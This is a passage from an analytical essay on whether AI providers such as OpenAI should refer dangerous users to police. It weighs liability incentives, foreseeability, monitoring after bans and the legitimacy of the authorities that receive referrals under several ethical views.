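OpenAI did not break down its referrals in the third quarter of 2026 by outcome or place, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027. That report would be far more useful if it showed how many referrals led the police to a real danger and how many frightened someone needlessly, though OpenAI can't know this unless the police tell it.

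The lawsuits only give OpenAI a reason to refer more people to the police. Bereaved families can show a court the harm a missed warning caused them, while a man whom the police visited by mistake may never learn who reported him. If OpenAI has to pay for the referrals it fails to make but not for those it makes wrongly, it will refer more people than it should.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as foreseeing a harm. OpenAI could foresee that a few of the users it banned for violence would attack someone, but perhaps not that this particular user would. Under the enterprise view, foreseeing the overall rate of attacks is enough, since an insurer needs only the rate. Under the shared-responsibility view, the provider's responsibility depends on what it knew about the particular case and what it did about the rate. Under the free-choice view, a provider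 that foresees a harm can be complicit in it, but the harm is still attributed to the person who chose to commit it.

The availability of substitutes matters mainly to people who judge a handover by its results. It makes little difference on the enterprise view, because whichever company sold the flag would pay.

The ability to see later use matters most to the shared-responsibility view, because a provider that can watch what happens knows more and can do more. Company A sees nothing after the handover, whereas OpenAI could read the attacker's chats until it banned her. The ban took away a tool she might have misused, but it also stopped OpenAI from seeing what she did next, and no one else had been told to watch her. A ban without a referral therefore needs more justification than either continued monitoring or a call to report the user. Under the enterprise view, a provider gains nothing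 by choosing not to monitor, because it pays either way.

The last distinction is whether the recipient is a legitimate public authority. If a police force works under law and courts can correct its mistakes, there is a good case for giving it the warning and letting it decide. A private company that withholds the warning makes a decision about public safety that nobody elected it to make. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, complained to NPR that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. Even a legitimate authority is not entitled to everything. British Columbia wants the chats partly as a litigant, so a company can reasonably ask it to get a court order.

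Service C is also a public authority, and its own rules allow what it does. But nobody reviews the detention beforehand, and the traveller has no court to turn to afterwards, so Agency B has much less reason to defer to Service C's judgement. OpenAI could face the same problem, since people use ChatGPT in many countries. The criteria it published in April concern how dangerous a user is to others, and do not mention how the police who receive a referral are likely to treat the user.
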